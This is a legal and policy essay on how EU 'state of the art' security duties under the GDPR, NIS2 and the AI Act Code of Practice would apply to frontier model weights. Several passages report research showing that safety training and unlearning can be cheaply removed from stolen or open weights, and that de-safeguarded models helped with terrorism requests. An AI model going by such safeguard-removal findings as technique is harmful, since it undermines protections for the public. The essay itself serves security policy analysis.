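# What a legal state-of-the-art security duty would require for frontier model weights

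## What model weights are and why the law might require their protection

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer stores them as a set of files that any suitable computer can load, so anyone who copies the files can run the model without the developer. The weights are often the most valuable thing that a frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence, owns.

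European law requires many organisations to secure what they hold with measures that reflect the "state of the art" and are proportionate to the risk. State of the art means the most effective measures that are available and shown to work, whether or not most organisations use them. Lawmakers wrote this standard with personal data and computer networks in mind. It fits model weights awkwardly, because a thief who copies them once can keep them permanently, and much of the resulting harm may fall on people other than the owner.

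### The file and its copies

The usual starting point on this subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It singles out weights because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: computing power, training data and researchers' improvements in method. Rebuilding the weights from scratch requires all of these, whereas a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the fixed structure into which the weights fit. RAND adds that the thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

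The prices RAND gathered in 2024 are out of date, but they still illustrate how much a thief could save by stealing a model instead of training one. OpenAI's GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At those prices, a thief could generate about 15 trillion tokens before spending as much on running the model as it had cost to train. This comparison understates the saving, because a thief also avoids paying for development work beyond the final training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

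How hard the file is to guard depends on how many copies exist and on whose machines. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how this changes over a model's life. During training, the weights change constantly and sit on a few clusters that the developer manages closely. Once the model goes on sale, the developer copies a finished version onto many machines, often rented from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and it stays in the memory of their chips for as long as the service runs. On rented machines, the developer controls the software, but the cloud company owns the servers and cables, and its other customers may share the network.

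RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations where another organisation runs the model on its own premises. Staff machines can be a sixth. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on the strongest form of data centre protection, said in the talk *Security* that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, though she expected this to become less common.

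Frontier weights run to terabytes, which helps defenders, because moving them out of a building takes time and leaves traces that can be detected. But customers expect the model to answer at any hour, so the developer cannot keep the weights offline in a vault as it might a backup tape. The weights are still easier to guard than the know-how behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can centralise its weights on secured servers, whereas its research ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and the memories of its staff.

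### Why a theft is permanent

Someone who steals model weights takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. RAND remarks that most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. If the developer does find out, it has no way to delete the copy from the thief's computers.

The theft also removes most of the safeguards that made the model safe to offer. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and run filters and monitoring alongside it. The filters and monitoring stay on the developer's servers. The refusal training is stolen with the weights, but it is easy to undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews a study in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with less than $200 of computing. Developers can instead try to delete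 dangerous knowledge from a model, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that researchers have broken the leading methods by further training on as few as ten unrelated examples.

*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on a pilot benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, reports how 27 models responded to requests for help with terrorism. Two of them, whose safety training had been deliberately removed, complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. The article also notes that removing safety training gets harder as models grow and can make them less capable. All this evidence comes mainly from models with published weights, since outsiders cannot run the experiment without the weights. There is little reason to expect a stolen model to resist this better, given that people have already removed the safety training from an open model with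 a trillion parameters.

The largest models need far more computing power than a home computer has, so a lone criminal with the weights file might be unable to run it. A state or a large company could run it and rent out access to others. Methods that would make weights useless without an authorised decryption step exist in theory, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of a frontier model.

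### Distillation, misuse and open release

Public argument about "stolen" AI often concerns something other than the theft of model weights. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of taking capabilities from American models on an industrial scale through distillation. According to the advisory, the companies sent millions of requests to the American services, collected the answers and trained their own models on them. They went through ordinary customer channels, cloud providers and resellers, in breach of the terms of use. The agencies call distillation legitimate and useful in research, but object to the scale and purpose of the companies' use of it and to the deception involved.

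Distillation produces an imitation of a model, which the imitator must still train and pay for, while the original weights stay on the developer's machines. RAND lists distillation among the ways to attack weights because its study covers mimicry as well as copying. A narrower definition that covers only copying is better for a legal duty to secure weights, because distillation involves no break-in. The countermeasures the agencies recommend against it, such as spotting suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers they get, also have little in common with measures that keep an intruder away from a file.

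Misuse through the developer's own service is a different problem from theft. Customers who ask for help with a crime sometimes get it, and about a third of all responses in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot gave real assistance. One of the studies in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* found that customers had even removed a closed model's safeguards through the retraining option its developer sold them. But the developer can see who is asking, tighten the filters, close the account or withdraw the model, and it loses all of these options once the weights are stolen.

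In an open release, the owner chooses to make a model's weights public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began serving its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. From then on, anyone could download them and nobody could recall them. The same is true when stolen weights are published. As RAND observes, a duty to secure weights has nothing left to protect once they are public. Whether a developer should publish weights at all is a separate policy question.

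The best objection to worrying about theft, however, is that a thief gains little if strong models are already free to download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than a hundred experts, estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. It is sensible to measure the danger by what they call marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what is already available. In computer hacking, that margin was large in the summer of 2026. British and American government testers ran Kimi K3 through a simulated attack of 32 steps for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to *Guardrails Under Test*, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American systems. A thief who took one of those systems would have gained that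 extra hacking ability, at least until open models caught up. So the case for protection is strongest for a developer's newest model and weakens as that model ages.

### Who bears the loss

Theft of the weights would hurt the developer itself. For many companies the trained model is the whole product, and Jain and colleagues note that a competitor holding the weights could serve it at negligible marginal cost. The sums at stake have grown quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that spending covers far more than one model.

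Losses to other people are harder to price. Whoever runs the model with its safeguards removed could use it for fraud, cyberattacks or worse. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that theft could also harm whole countries, because a rival that steals weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" and make the race between states more dangerous. "Years" seems too long, at least for weights alone, when the lead is less than a year, but the argument also holds for a smaller loss.

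A company that weighs security spending only against its own losses will leave out the losses that theft causes others. If a measure lowers the yearly probability of theft by *d*, and theft would cost the developer *L* and everyone else *P*, the measure is worth buying for the developer when it costs less than *d × L* a year. It is worth buying for society when it costs less than *d × (L + P)*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure costs €50 million a year and lowers the probability by one percentage point, and that theft would cost the developer €3 billion and others €4 billion. The developer would avoid an average of €30 million a year in losses, which is less than the measure costs, so it declines. Society as a whole would avoid €70 million a year, so the measure should be bought.

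The gap between *L* and *P* may be widest when the thief is a foreign intelligence service, the kind of thief governments fear most. If the service runs the stolen model in secret, it takes no customers from the developer, so *L* is small while *P* may be very large.

Competition makes the problem worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which recommends a high level of security for models able to automate AI research but says that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". In the same framework, the developer judges that stricter security for some models that could help with weapons is not worth the "costs to innovation". The argument for acting together has force, whether or not it is self-interested. If a developer slows its own research to protect its weights, the public gains little when an attacker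 can steal an equally capable model from a less careful rival. A law that binds all developers would remove this reason for delay, at least among those within its reach.

Nobody should therefore expect the commercial motive alone to produce the right amount of protection. Bengio and colleagues say of AI risks generally that developers bear only part of the potential cost. This does not prove that developers underprotect their weights today, and if *L* alone already justified every worthwhile measure, a legal duty would add only paperwork. Governments have other ways to correct underprotection, including liability for damage, insurance requirements and subsidies. A security duty differs in that a regulator can enforce it before anything goes wrong.

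### Rules, standards and the form of a duty

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule specifies in advance what a company must do, such as "encrypt all stored weights". A standard sets a criterion, such as "appropriate security", and leaves a regulator or court to decide afterwards whether the company met it. (Technical standards, the documents that bodies such as ISO publish, are different and usually look more like rules.) Rules are easy to check but go out of date, while standards keep up with technology but leave companies unsure what they must do.

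RAND describes much the same trade-off among security frameworks. Flexible frameworks let each organisation define its own requirements, so organisations can differ wildly on what robust security requires. RAND considers this reasonable when a company is mainly responsible for its own economic health, but troublesome when its security matters to society at large. Prescriptive frameworks are clearer, but they can lead an organisation to focus on a checklist instead of its particular weaknesses.

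A second distinction, familiar from French civil law, is between duties of result and duties of means. A duty of result requires a particular outcome, so a developer would be in breach if its weights were stolen, however careful it had been. A duty of means requires proper effort. A doctor, for example, normally owes the patient competent treatment but not a cure. Under a duty of means, a theft would not by itself prove a breach, and a developer with poor security would be in breach even if no one ever stole its weights. A duty to take state-of-the-art measures in proportion to the risk is both a standard and a duty of means.

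The form of the legislation matters as well. An EU regulation applies directly to companies in every member state. An EU directive instructs the member states to reach a goal through their own legislation, so a company answers to the national statute, and the details vary from country to country. Three such laws matter most here:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations that handle personal data to keep it secure.
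- The NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires organisations in listed sectors to manage the risks to their networks and information systems.
- The AI Act, a regulation of 2024, places cybersecurity duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, among others.

If the European formula applied to model weights, a frontier developer would have to give them protection that reflects the state of the art and is proportionate to the risk. RAND's proposals range from ordinary office security to defences against the most capable states, and the formula does not specify which level of security would be enough.

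## What "state of the art" means in European law

EU security statutes use the phrase "state of the art" without defining it. The fullest account comes from *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), in which the German Federal Constitutional Court decided whether a similarly vague phrase was precise enough to govern the licensing of a nuclear reactor. The court distinguished three levels of technical standard that a statute can require, and lawyers and security specialists have since applied them to computers.

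### The three steps of the Kalkar decision

In December 1972, German authorities granted a first construction permit for a plutonium-producing fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A farmer with land within a mile of the site sued to stop it. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the constitutional court.

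The constitutional judges upheld the wording. They thought that an open standard would protect people better than rigid rules, and they accepted the legal uncertainty that comes with it. They compared three phrases that a legislature can choose from:

| Step | Test for a measure | How a court finds out | If nobody can yet build the necessary measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Most practitioners accept it, and it has stood the test of practice | It establishes the majority opinion among practitioners | The operator need not have it |
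| State of the art | It is among the most effective available, even if most practitioners do not use it | It weighs expert evidence on disputed technical questions | The operator must use the best measure that exists |
| State of science and technology | The latest research shows it to be necessary | It examines current research | The authority must refuse the licence |

Generally accepted rules are the easiest to apply. According to the legal scholar Schmitz in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, German lawyers presume that technical standards, such as those of the national standards body DIN, reflect these rules, although a party can rebut this with evidence. The drawback of generally accepted rules is that they follow majority opinion, which lags behind technology.

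A statute that refers to the state of the art avoids this lag, since a measure can qualify before most practitioners have accepted it. But proof becomes harder, because a judge can no longer settle the matter by looking up a technical standard and has to decide who is right when experts disagree about what works.

The Atomic Energy Act went further still and referred to the state of science and technology. As Schmitz explains, this includes the latest scientific knowledge, whether or not anyone can put it into practice. The Act allowed a licence only if every necessary precaution was taken, so if science showed that a precaution was necessary and engineers could not yet build it, that was a reason to refuse the licence. The judges still accepted a residual risk, provided that the probability of an accident was as low as possible, and lower still where the possible damage was more serious.

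The choice of step matters most when no existing measure is good enough. An operator bound by the state of the art still meets its duty by adopting the best measure available, even if a strong attacker could defeat it, whereas one bound by the state of science and technology would have to stop operating.

### Carrying the scale into EU law

Schmitz proposes using the same scale for EU information security law. The GDPR, the EU's telecommunications code and the 2016 NIS Directive, which NIS2 replaced, all refer to the state of the art without defining it. She thinks legislators left the term open on purpose. The Kalkar scale helps because it defines the term by its position between two other terms. This definition doesn't depend on anything specific to reactors, so a court could use it for any technology.

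EU environmental law offers some support. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 defines "best available techniques" as the most effective techniques that a sector could adopt under economically and technically viable conditions, whether or not anyone in the country concerned uses them. German emissions law uses both this term and "state of the art", and according to Schmitz there seems to be a consensus that the state of the art is at least as demanding.

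More importantly, Schmitz argues that availability is objective, so a measure on the general market counts as available even if a particular company cannot afford it. Her reason is that the GDPR lists the cost of implementation separately from the state of the art, which it would have little reason to do if a company's budget already helped decide what counted as state of the art. High cost may justify a company in doing less, but it does not lower the standard. She allows one possible exception, for a tool that its only vendor offers to competitors on abusive terms.

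The scale does not seem to be unique to Germany. *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a comparative legal opinion for the Swiss environment office (BAFU), found many different technology clauses in EU and Swiss law, but sorted them into the same three types as those of Germany and Austria.

None of this binds the EU's Court of Justice, which normally interprets the terms of EU law independently of any national legal system. The Kalkar judges also discussed the state of the art only for comparison, because the statute they were interpreting used the highest standard.

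EU statutes are equally authoritative in every official language, but the versions of the GDPR differ slightly. The German text has *Stand der Technik* and the Spanish *estado de la técnica*, whereas the French has *état des connaissances*, or "state of knowledge", which sounds more like the top of the German scale. The English phrase is also ambiguous. Schmitz points out that it can refer to a product liability defence for manufacturers who could not have discovered a defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That meaning is again closer to the state of science and technology.

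When the language versions of a statute diverge, the Court of Justice looks at its purpose and structure, and here the structure supports Schmitz's reading. The GDPR and NIS2 both mention the cost of implementation alongside the state of the art, and nobody can price a measure that does not exist yet. The middle of the scale is therefore the most plausible reading of both laws, although it is a scholar's proposal and not settled law.

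### How TeleTrusT rates a security measure

A court that accepted the scale would still need to know whether a particular measure qualifies. The German IT security association TeleTrusT has published a guideline on this since 2016, and since 2019 in cooperation with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The current edition dates from June 2025. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025) says the guideline is not legally binding but is widely used in audits, procurement and supervision, and predicts that authorities and courts will rely on it.

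Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023), who wrote the previous edition, define the state of the art as the best performance of a security measure available on the market to achieve the legal security objective. UNINET's *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), a presentation by an Austrian consultancy that contributes to the guideline, uses the same definition and the same two criteria, which are recognition by experts and proof in practice. A rating proceeds as follows:

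1. A contributor describes the measure in a standard template.
2. The template asks several simple questions about each criterion. Every question has three possible answers, which correspond to the three Kalkar steps, and whoever answers must give reasons.
3. A point system turns the answers into average scores, which place the measure on a chart. Proof in practice runs along the horizontal axis and recognition up the vertical one.
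4. IT security experts evaluate the contribution anonymously, and a panel discusses the results. It either accepts the contribution or sends it back with reasons, and the contributor can then revise it.

On the chart, measures to the left of market entry belong to the state of science, however highly experts rate them. A measure enters the state-of-the-art zone once it is on sale. Proven and standardised measures are in the upper right corner, the zone for the generally accepted rules. The strip along the bottom contains measures that hardly any expert recommends, including old ones that attackers have learned to defeat.

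Multi-factor authentication, for example, requires a person logging in to present at least two different kinds of evidence: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone or a hardware key; or something about their body, such as a fingerprint. Products have been on sale for many years, so the measure is well past market entry. Experts recommend it almost everywhere, and long use has shown that it stops many intruders who have only stolen a password. Suppose an answer scores 1 point for the state of science, 2 for the state of the art and 3 for generally accepted rules. With hypothetical scores of 2, 2 and 3 on the three questions for each criterion, both averages would be about 2.3, which would put the measure in the middle zone, some way towards the upper right. UNINET does rate multi-factor authentication as state of the art, and Clyde & Co report that the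 2025 edition keeps it as a core measure.

Multi-factor authentication covers methods of very different strength, however. Many services text a code to the user's phone, but a criminal can build a fake login page that collects the password and code and passes them to the real site within seconds. A hardware key that follows the FIDO standard ties its response to the address of the genuine site, so the fake page receives nothing it can use. LSI's *Phishing-resistente Multifaktor-Authentifizierung* (2025), published in September by Bavaria's IT security authority, is a guide to such methods. If the state of the art means the best performance on the market, texted codes have probably dropped to the level of generally accepted rules. A company that uses them for multi-factor authentication may then be behind the state of the art without realising it.

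It is also unclear how much proof a new product needs. Bartels and colleagues place a measure in the middle zone as soon as it goes on sale, but elsewhere they require a state-of-the-art product to have passed tests in practice. The consultancy UNINET gives what it calls a constructed example of a measure that is not yet state of the art: post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The example is debatable, because major browsers and messaging apps had shipped such encryption by 2024. The Kalkar judges did not require practical confirmation. German emissions law takes a middle course. It requires signs that a technique is suitable in practice and gives special weight to comparable techniques that have already worked. That seems the most sensible reading for security too, so a measure would need real evidence that it works but not a long record of general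 use.

### A moving standard

Measures tend to pass through the steps in order. According to Bartels and colleagues, a measure begins in research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and joins the generally accepted rules as it spreads and standards bodies write it down. If experts later lose confidence in it, nobody should use it any more. The move out of research is easy to date because a product launch marks it. General acceptance comes gradually, and Schmitz warns that courts may have to take up disputes among technicians to decide whether a measure has reached it.

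A company can therefore fall behind the state of the art without changing anything. The GDPR's article on data protection by design explicitly requires an organisation to take the state of the art into account both when it chooses its methods and while it is processing the data. The first NIS Directive mentioned no point in time, but Schmitz infers from its purpose that organisations had to keep adapting their measures. Installing updates is not enough for this. Bartels and colleagues expect a company to regularly compare its measures with the alternatives on the market, using a transparent method.

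The standard also differs from industry custom, which is roughly what the generally accepted rules describe. If every company in a sector neglects a good measure that is on sale, the state of the art still requires it, even though custom does not. Otherwise an industry could lower its own legal duty by doing little.

In practice, industry custom can still influence what counts as state of the art. German law lets operators of critical infrastructure propose security standards for their own sector, which the BSI, the federal office for information security, can approve. The water industry obtained the first approval in August 2017. Bartels and colleagues complain that it remains unclear how the industry selected its measures and by what criteria the BSI accepted them as state of the art. Schmitz argues that industry associations want approval for what they already consider best practice, which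 may fall short of the state of the art.

TeleTrusT's own ratings could err in the other direction. Many of the guideline's contributors work for companies that sell security products or advice, which gain when the law requires more of either. Scoring anonymously offers some protection against this bias, but less than using reviewers with no financial interest would.

### "Take into account" and "comply"

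After a court establishes what the state of the art is, it must decide how closely an organisation has to follow it, which depends partly on the statute's wording. The GDPR tells organisations to choose appropriate measures "taking into account" the state of the art, and NIS2 uses the same phrase. The first NIS Directive used "having regard to". Under all three, the state of the art is one of several factors, and the organisation weighs it against the risk and the cost.

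NIS2 sets a minimum that member states may exceed, and Germany has done so. Its implementing statute, in force since December 2025, provides that security measures "should comply with" the state of the art (*sollen den Stand der Technik einhalten*). In German legal drafting, *sollen* usually means "must, except in unusual cases". Germany's IT Security Act of 2015 used the same verb for operators of critical infrastructure.

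Suppose a company protects a customer database with texted login codes, although phishing-resistant keys are on sale. The GDPR requires the company to know that the keys exist and to consider using them. It may keep the codes if the data are harmless enough or if the keys are too expensive for the risk they would remove. Bartels and colleagues stress that it must also document how it took the state of the art into account.

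If the German NIS2 statute covers the company, it is expected to use the keys unless it has a reason not to. It might have one, because the same statute asks only for proportionate measures. The two wordings therefore differ mostly in what the organisation has to justify. Under "take into account", it strikes its own balance and has to defend that balance as reasonable, whereas under "comply" the default is already set and it has to argue for an exception. This matters most in close cases, where the evidence on cost and benefit is thin. A company with a great deal at stake may need the same measures under either wording, since a high risk leaves few good reasons for doing less.

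### The definition in the AI Code of Practice

EU rules for AI models have their own definition of "state of the art." The July 2025 Code of Practice is voluntary, and providers of general-purpose AI models can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Its security section, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only systemic-risk models, the general-purpose models subject to the Act's strictest duties. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have those duties.

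The chapter's glossary defines three terms that form a ladder:

- **Best practice** is what the providers of systemic-risk models accept among themselves as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks at a given time.
- **State of the art** is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
- **Appropriate** means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the provider gets there through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

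The chapter's recitals, which set out its principles, connect the three. Appropriate measures will often have to be "at least the state of the art", unless the provider can conclusively rule out systemic risk with a less advanced measure. This is closer to the German "comply" than to the GDPR's "taking into account", because the provider needs a strong reason to do less. The word "often" softens the requirement, as does another recital calling for proportionality. Providers must also record why they chose a best practice, a state-of-the-art measure or a more innovative one, and show that record to the EU's AI Office on request.

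Best practice in this sense resembles the generally accepted rules of technology, since both depend on what practitioners accept. But the relevant practitioners under the Code are perhaps a dozen competing companies, rather than the whole profession as in the Kalkar test, so one large provider could shift what counts as accepted by changing its methods.

The Code's "state of the art" is harder to place. The words "research" and "forefront" point towards the state of science and technology. But the definition of "appropriate" mentions measures "that go beyond the state of the art", so the term cannot be meant to cover everything science has to offer. It also does not extend to precautions that are necessary but impossible to build. The best match is the upper edge of the German middle step, with some overlap into research.

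That overlap would matter in practice if a frontier developer built a tool to isolate its model weights, used it successfully and published the design, but no vendor sold anything like it. By TeleTrusT's definition, the tool would not be state of the art, because it is not on the market. Under the Code it probably would be, as part of the forefront of technology, and other providers would have to consider building their own. The Code's approach suits this industry better, since the largest developers can build security tools that nobody sells. But it also makes the duty less predictable, because a published research result is a vaguer marker than a product launch.

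Under the Code, the phrase "beyond best practice" also has the odd result that a measure stops being state of the art once all providers accept it as the best, because it is then best practice. On the German scale, a measure can be in general use and still be the most effective one available, in which case an operator who has it is doing as well as anyone can. Read literally, the Code would require a provider that already used the best measure in existence to look for something better in research. However, the definition of "appropriate" allows a provider to rely on best practice where that is enough to deal with the risk.

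## How the law weighs risk against cost

The GDPR and NIS2 each have one article listing the factors that an organisation must weigh alongside the state of the art, and the two lists partly overlap.

### The factors in the two statutes

Article 32 of the GDPR (Regulation (EU) 2016/679) binds both the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 21 of NIS2 binds "essential" and "important" entities, which are mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors.

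| Factor | GDPR, Article 32(1) | NIS2, Article 21(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Available measures | "the state of the art" | "the state-of-the-art" and, where applicable, "relevant European and international standards" |
| Cost | "the costs of implementation" | "the cost of implementation" |
| Activity | "the nature, scope, context and purposes of processing" | Not listed |
| Likelihood and severity | "the risk of varying likelihood and severity" | "the likelihood of occurrence of incidents and their severity" |
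| Harm that counts | Harm to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons" | Includes "societal and economic impact" |
| Exposure | Not listed | "the degree of the entity's exposure to risks" |
| Size | Not listed | "the entity's size" |
| Required result | Security "appropriate to the risk" | Security "appropriate to the risks posed" |

Exposure and size appear only in NIS2. A company that foreign intelligence services target is more exposed, so it needs stronger protection. Small organisations usually face a lighter duty, since a fixed cost burdens them more. But a start-up of eighty people could hold a very capable model whose theft would do severe damage. Severity should probably outweigh size in that case, because the damage does not depend on how many people the company employs.

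Both articles also name particular measures. The GDPR lists four, including encryption and regular testing, but requires them only "as appropriate". NIS2 lists ten and requires organisations to adopt "at least" those, including access control, supply chain security and staff training. An organisation under NIS2 therefore cannot argue that access control is too expensive to have at all, though it can argue about how elaborate the controls need to be. Encryption and multi-factor authentication are also on the NIS2 list, but are required only "where appropriate".

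### Proposed changes to the wording

The European Commission has proposed to simplify both laws. Its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would amend the GDPR on matters such as the definition of personal data and the training of AI, but leave Article 32 unchanged. The member states' governments agreed on their own position in October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations had to wait for the European Parliament to agree on its position. An earlier Council draft, *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026), extended the GDPR's article on data protection by design to processors and kept both the state of the art and the cost of implementation as factors.

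For NIS2, the omnibus deals mainly with incident reporting and overlaps with sector-specific laws, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The European Commission's separate *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would change more, but within Article 21 it amends only paragraph 5, which lets the Commission issue detailed technical requirements. Under the amendment, member states could no longer add their own technical requirements where the Commission had issued some. *Easing the NIS2 Burden*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also concludes that the proposal does not materially alter the core duties. The factors in the table therefore still apply, and the Commission's proposals would not change them.

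### Whose harm counts

Under the GDPR, the relevant risk is to natural persons, meaning people and not companies. *Recital 83*, reproduced by activeMind.legal, explains Article 32 and mentions "physical, material or non-material damage". The damage must come from the processing of personal data. Harm to people whose private details a thief extracted from a stolen model would therefore count, but a bank's loss would not if the thief used the model to break into it, and neither would the developer's loss of business.

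Some of the harms that do count are hard to price. Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the AI Act counts intangible harms, such as discrimination and the erosion of privacy, as risks but sets no numerical thresholds for them. The same difficulty arises under the GDPR. A regulator can judge whether a leak of medical records is worse than a leak of email addresses, but has no agreed way to express the difference in euros.

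NIS2 covers a wider range of harm. The measures it requires must limit the impact of incidents on a service's recipients and on other services, and the severity of an incident includes its effect on society and the economy. Its recitals (on EUR-Lex) also mention "societal risks" and the criticality of the organisation. This language suits a power company or hospital whose failure would disrupt other people's lives. It fits a theft of model weights less clearly, because the developer's service could continue without interruption.

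The text nevertheless supports counting such a theft. According to the recitals, organisations must guard against theft, among other events, and should counter industrial espionage. Under Article 23, an organisation must report an incident if it could cause "considerable material or non-material damage" to other people or companies. If damage to others is serious enough to require a report, it should presumably also affect how well the organisation must protect itself beforehand.

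Data protection law already counts harm from crimes committed after a data breach. The GDPR's recitals give identity theft and fraud, which criminals commit after obtaining the data, as examples of damage. A court that followed the same reasoning under NIS2 would count at least the foreseeable misuse of a stolen model, even if the developer argued that this harm was too remote because it depended on what the thief did later. How far a court would go is uncertain, especially for harm outside the EU, because Article 21 does not specify whose society and economy it means.

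### A worked example

Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, justifies mandatory state-of-the-art or best-practice security on the grounds that a failure can cost far more than prevention. This is true but leaves out the probability of failure. A measure that costs $1 billion is a bad purchase if it prevents a $100 billion loss that had almost no chance of happening.

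Suppose, with invented figures, that a security measure costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance that someone steals a developer's weights from 5 percent to 1 percent. A theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $100 billion. If only the developer's loss counts, the reduction is worth 4 percent of $5 billion, or $200 million a year, and the measure is far too expensive. If all losses count, the reduction is worth 4 percent of $105 billion, or $4.2 billion a year, which is more than four times the measure's cost.

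The law could also count only some of the losses to others. Suppose that, of the $100 billion, $1 billion is harm to people whose personal data the thief extracts and $20 billion is harm inside the EU.

| Losses that count | Loss from one theft | Yearly benefit of the measure | Worth $1 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | $5 billion | $200 million | No |
| Harm through personal data (GDPR) | $1 billion | $40 million | No |
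| The developer's own and all harm in the EU (narrow reading of NIS2) | $25 billion | $1 billion | Breaks even |
| All losses (broad reading of NIS2) | $105 billion | $4.2 billion | Yes |

The measure, the thief and the probabilities are the same in every row, so the answer depends only on whose losses count. With these figures, the GDPR would require less security than the developer would choose out of self-interest, because it leaves out nearly everything that makes the theft of a powerful model dangerous. A company could therefore fully comply with the GDPR and still protect its weights far less than society would want.

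Neither statute prescribes this calculation. It resembles the Hand formula, a test from American negligence law that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent under the formula if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size. The formula counts the victim's injury, so a test that counted only the developer's losses would be unusual as a legal standard, though normal in business.

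### What cost can and cannot excuse

The recital on Article 32 refers to the "costs of implementation in relation to the risks". It may therefore be reasonable to spend $1 billion to remove a great risk but not $10,000 to remove a trivial one. How much money the company has is a separate question, which is consistent with Schmitz's argument that a measure can be state of the art even if a company cannot afford it.

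The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, discussed cost in its 2020 guidelines on data protection by design. The guidelines concern Article 25 of the GDPR, which lists almost the same factors as Article 32. Under the guidelines, cost includes time and staff as well as money, and an organisation need not spend a disproportionate amount if a less demanding measure is also effective. The organisation may consider cost when deciding how to protect people's data, but not as a reason for failing to protect it.

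The reference to alternatives can change the result of the example above. Suppose the developer could instead buy a simpler measure for $100 million a year that cuts the chance of theft from 5 percent to 1.5 percent. The expensive measure would then cut it by only another half a percentage point, for another $900 million a year. Even with all losses counted, that half point is worth $525 million a year, so the developer could reasonably choose the simpler measure, although the expensive one looked well worth its price compared with doing nothing. A developer that argues that a measure costs too much should therefore show what else it considered and how much protection it would lose.

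Both articles can also be read more strictly. They require a level of security appropriate to the *risk*, and they list cost only among the factors to consider. On this reading, cost may help an organisation choose between measures that all reach the required level, but it cannot lower that level. The EDPB leans towards this reading in its guidelines, since it expects an organisation to respect the data protection principles whatever the cost.

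The looser reading, under which cost also affects the required level of security, is more convincing. The recital weighs costs against risks, which would be pointless if risk alone determined the level. Under NIS2's recitals, measures should be proportionate "to avoid imposing a disproportionate financial and administrative burden". Almost any system could be made slightly more secure at enormous expense, so if cost were ignored, there would be no obvious point at which a company had done enough. The strict reading is still right that a company cannot leave a grave risk in place merely because a measure well worth its price would reduce profits.

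A company that cannot afford the protection its activity needs has to consider changing the activity. A company that handles personal data could collect less of it. A developer could keep fewer copies of its weights or let fewer people use them, and either change might cost less than guarding every existing copy.

The largest cost for developers may be slower research rather than equipment. The EDPB counts time and staff as costs of implementation, so researchers' lost hours should count too. The fear that a rival will gain ground is a weaker justification for omitting a security measure. The recitals of both laws relate the cost of a measure to the risk it addresses, and a competitor's progress does not make a theft less harmful. If every developer could justify weak security by pointing to its rivals' weak security, the duty would have little effect on any of them.

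NIS2 also requires an organisation that discovers it lacks one of the required measures to correct this "without undue delay", though the correction need only be proportionate. Its management, which sets the budget, must approve the security measures and can be liable for breaches.

### Missing numbers and permanent losses

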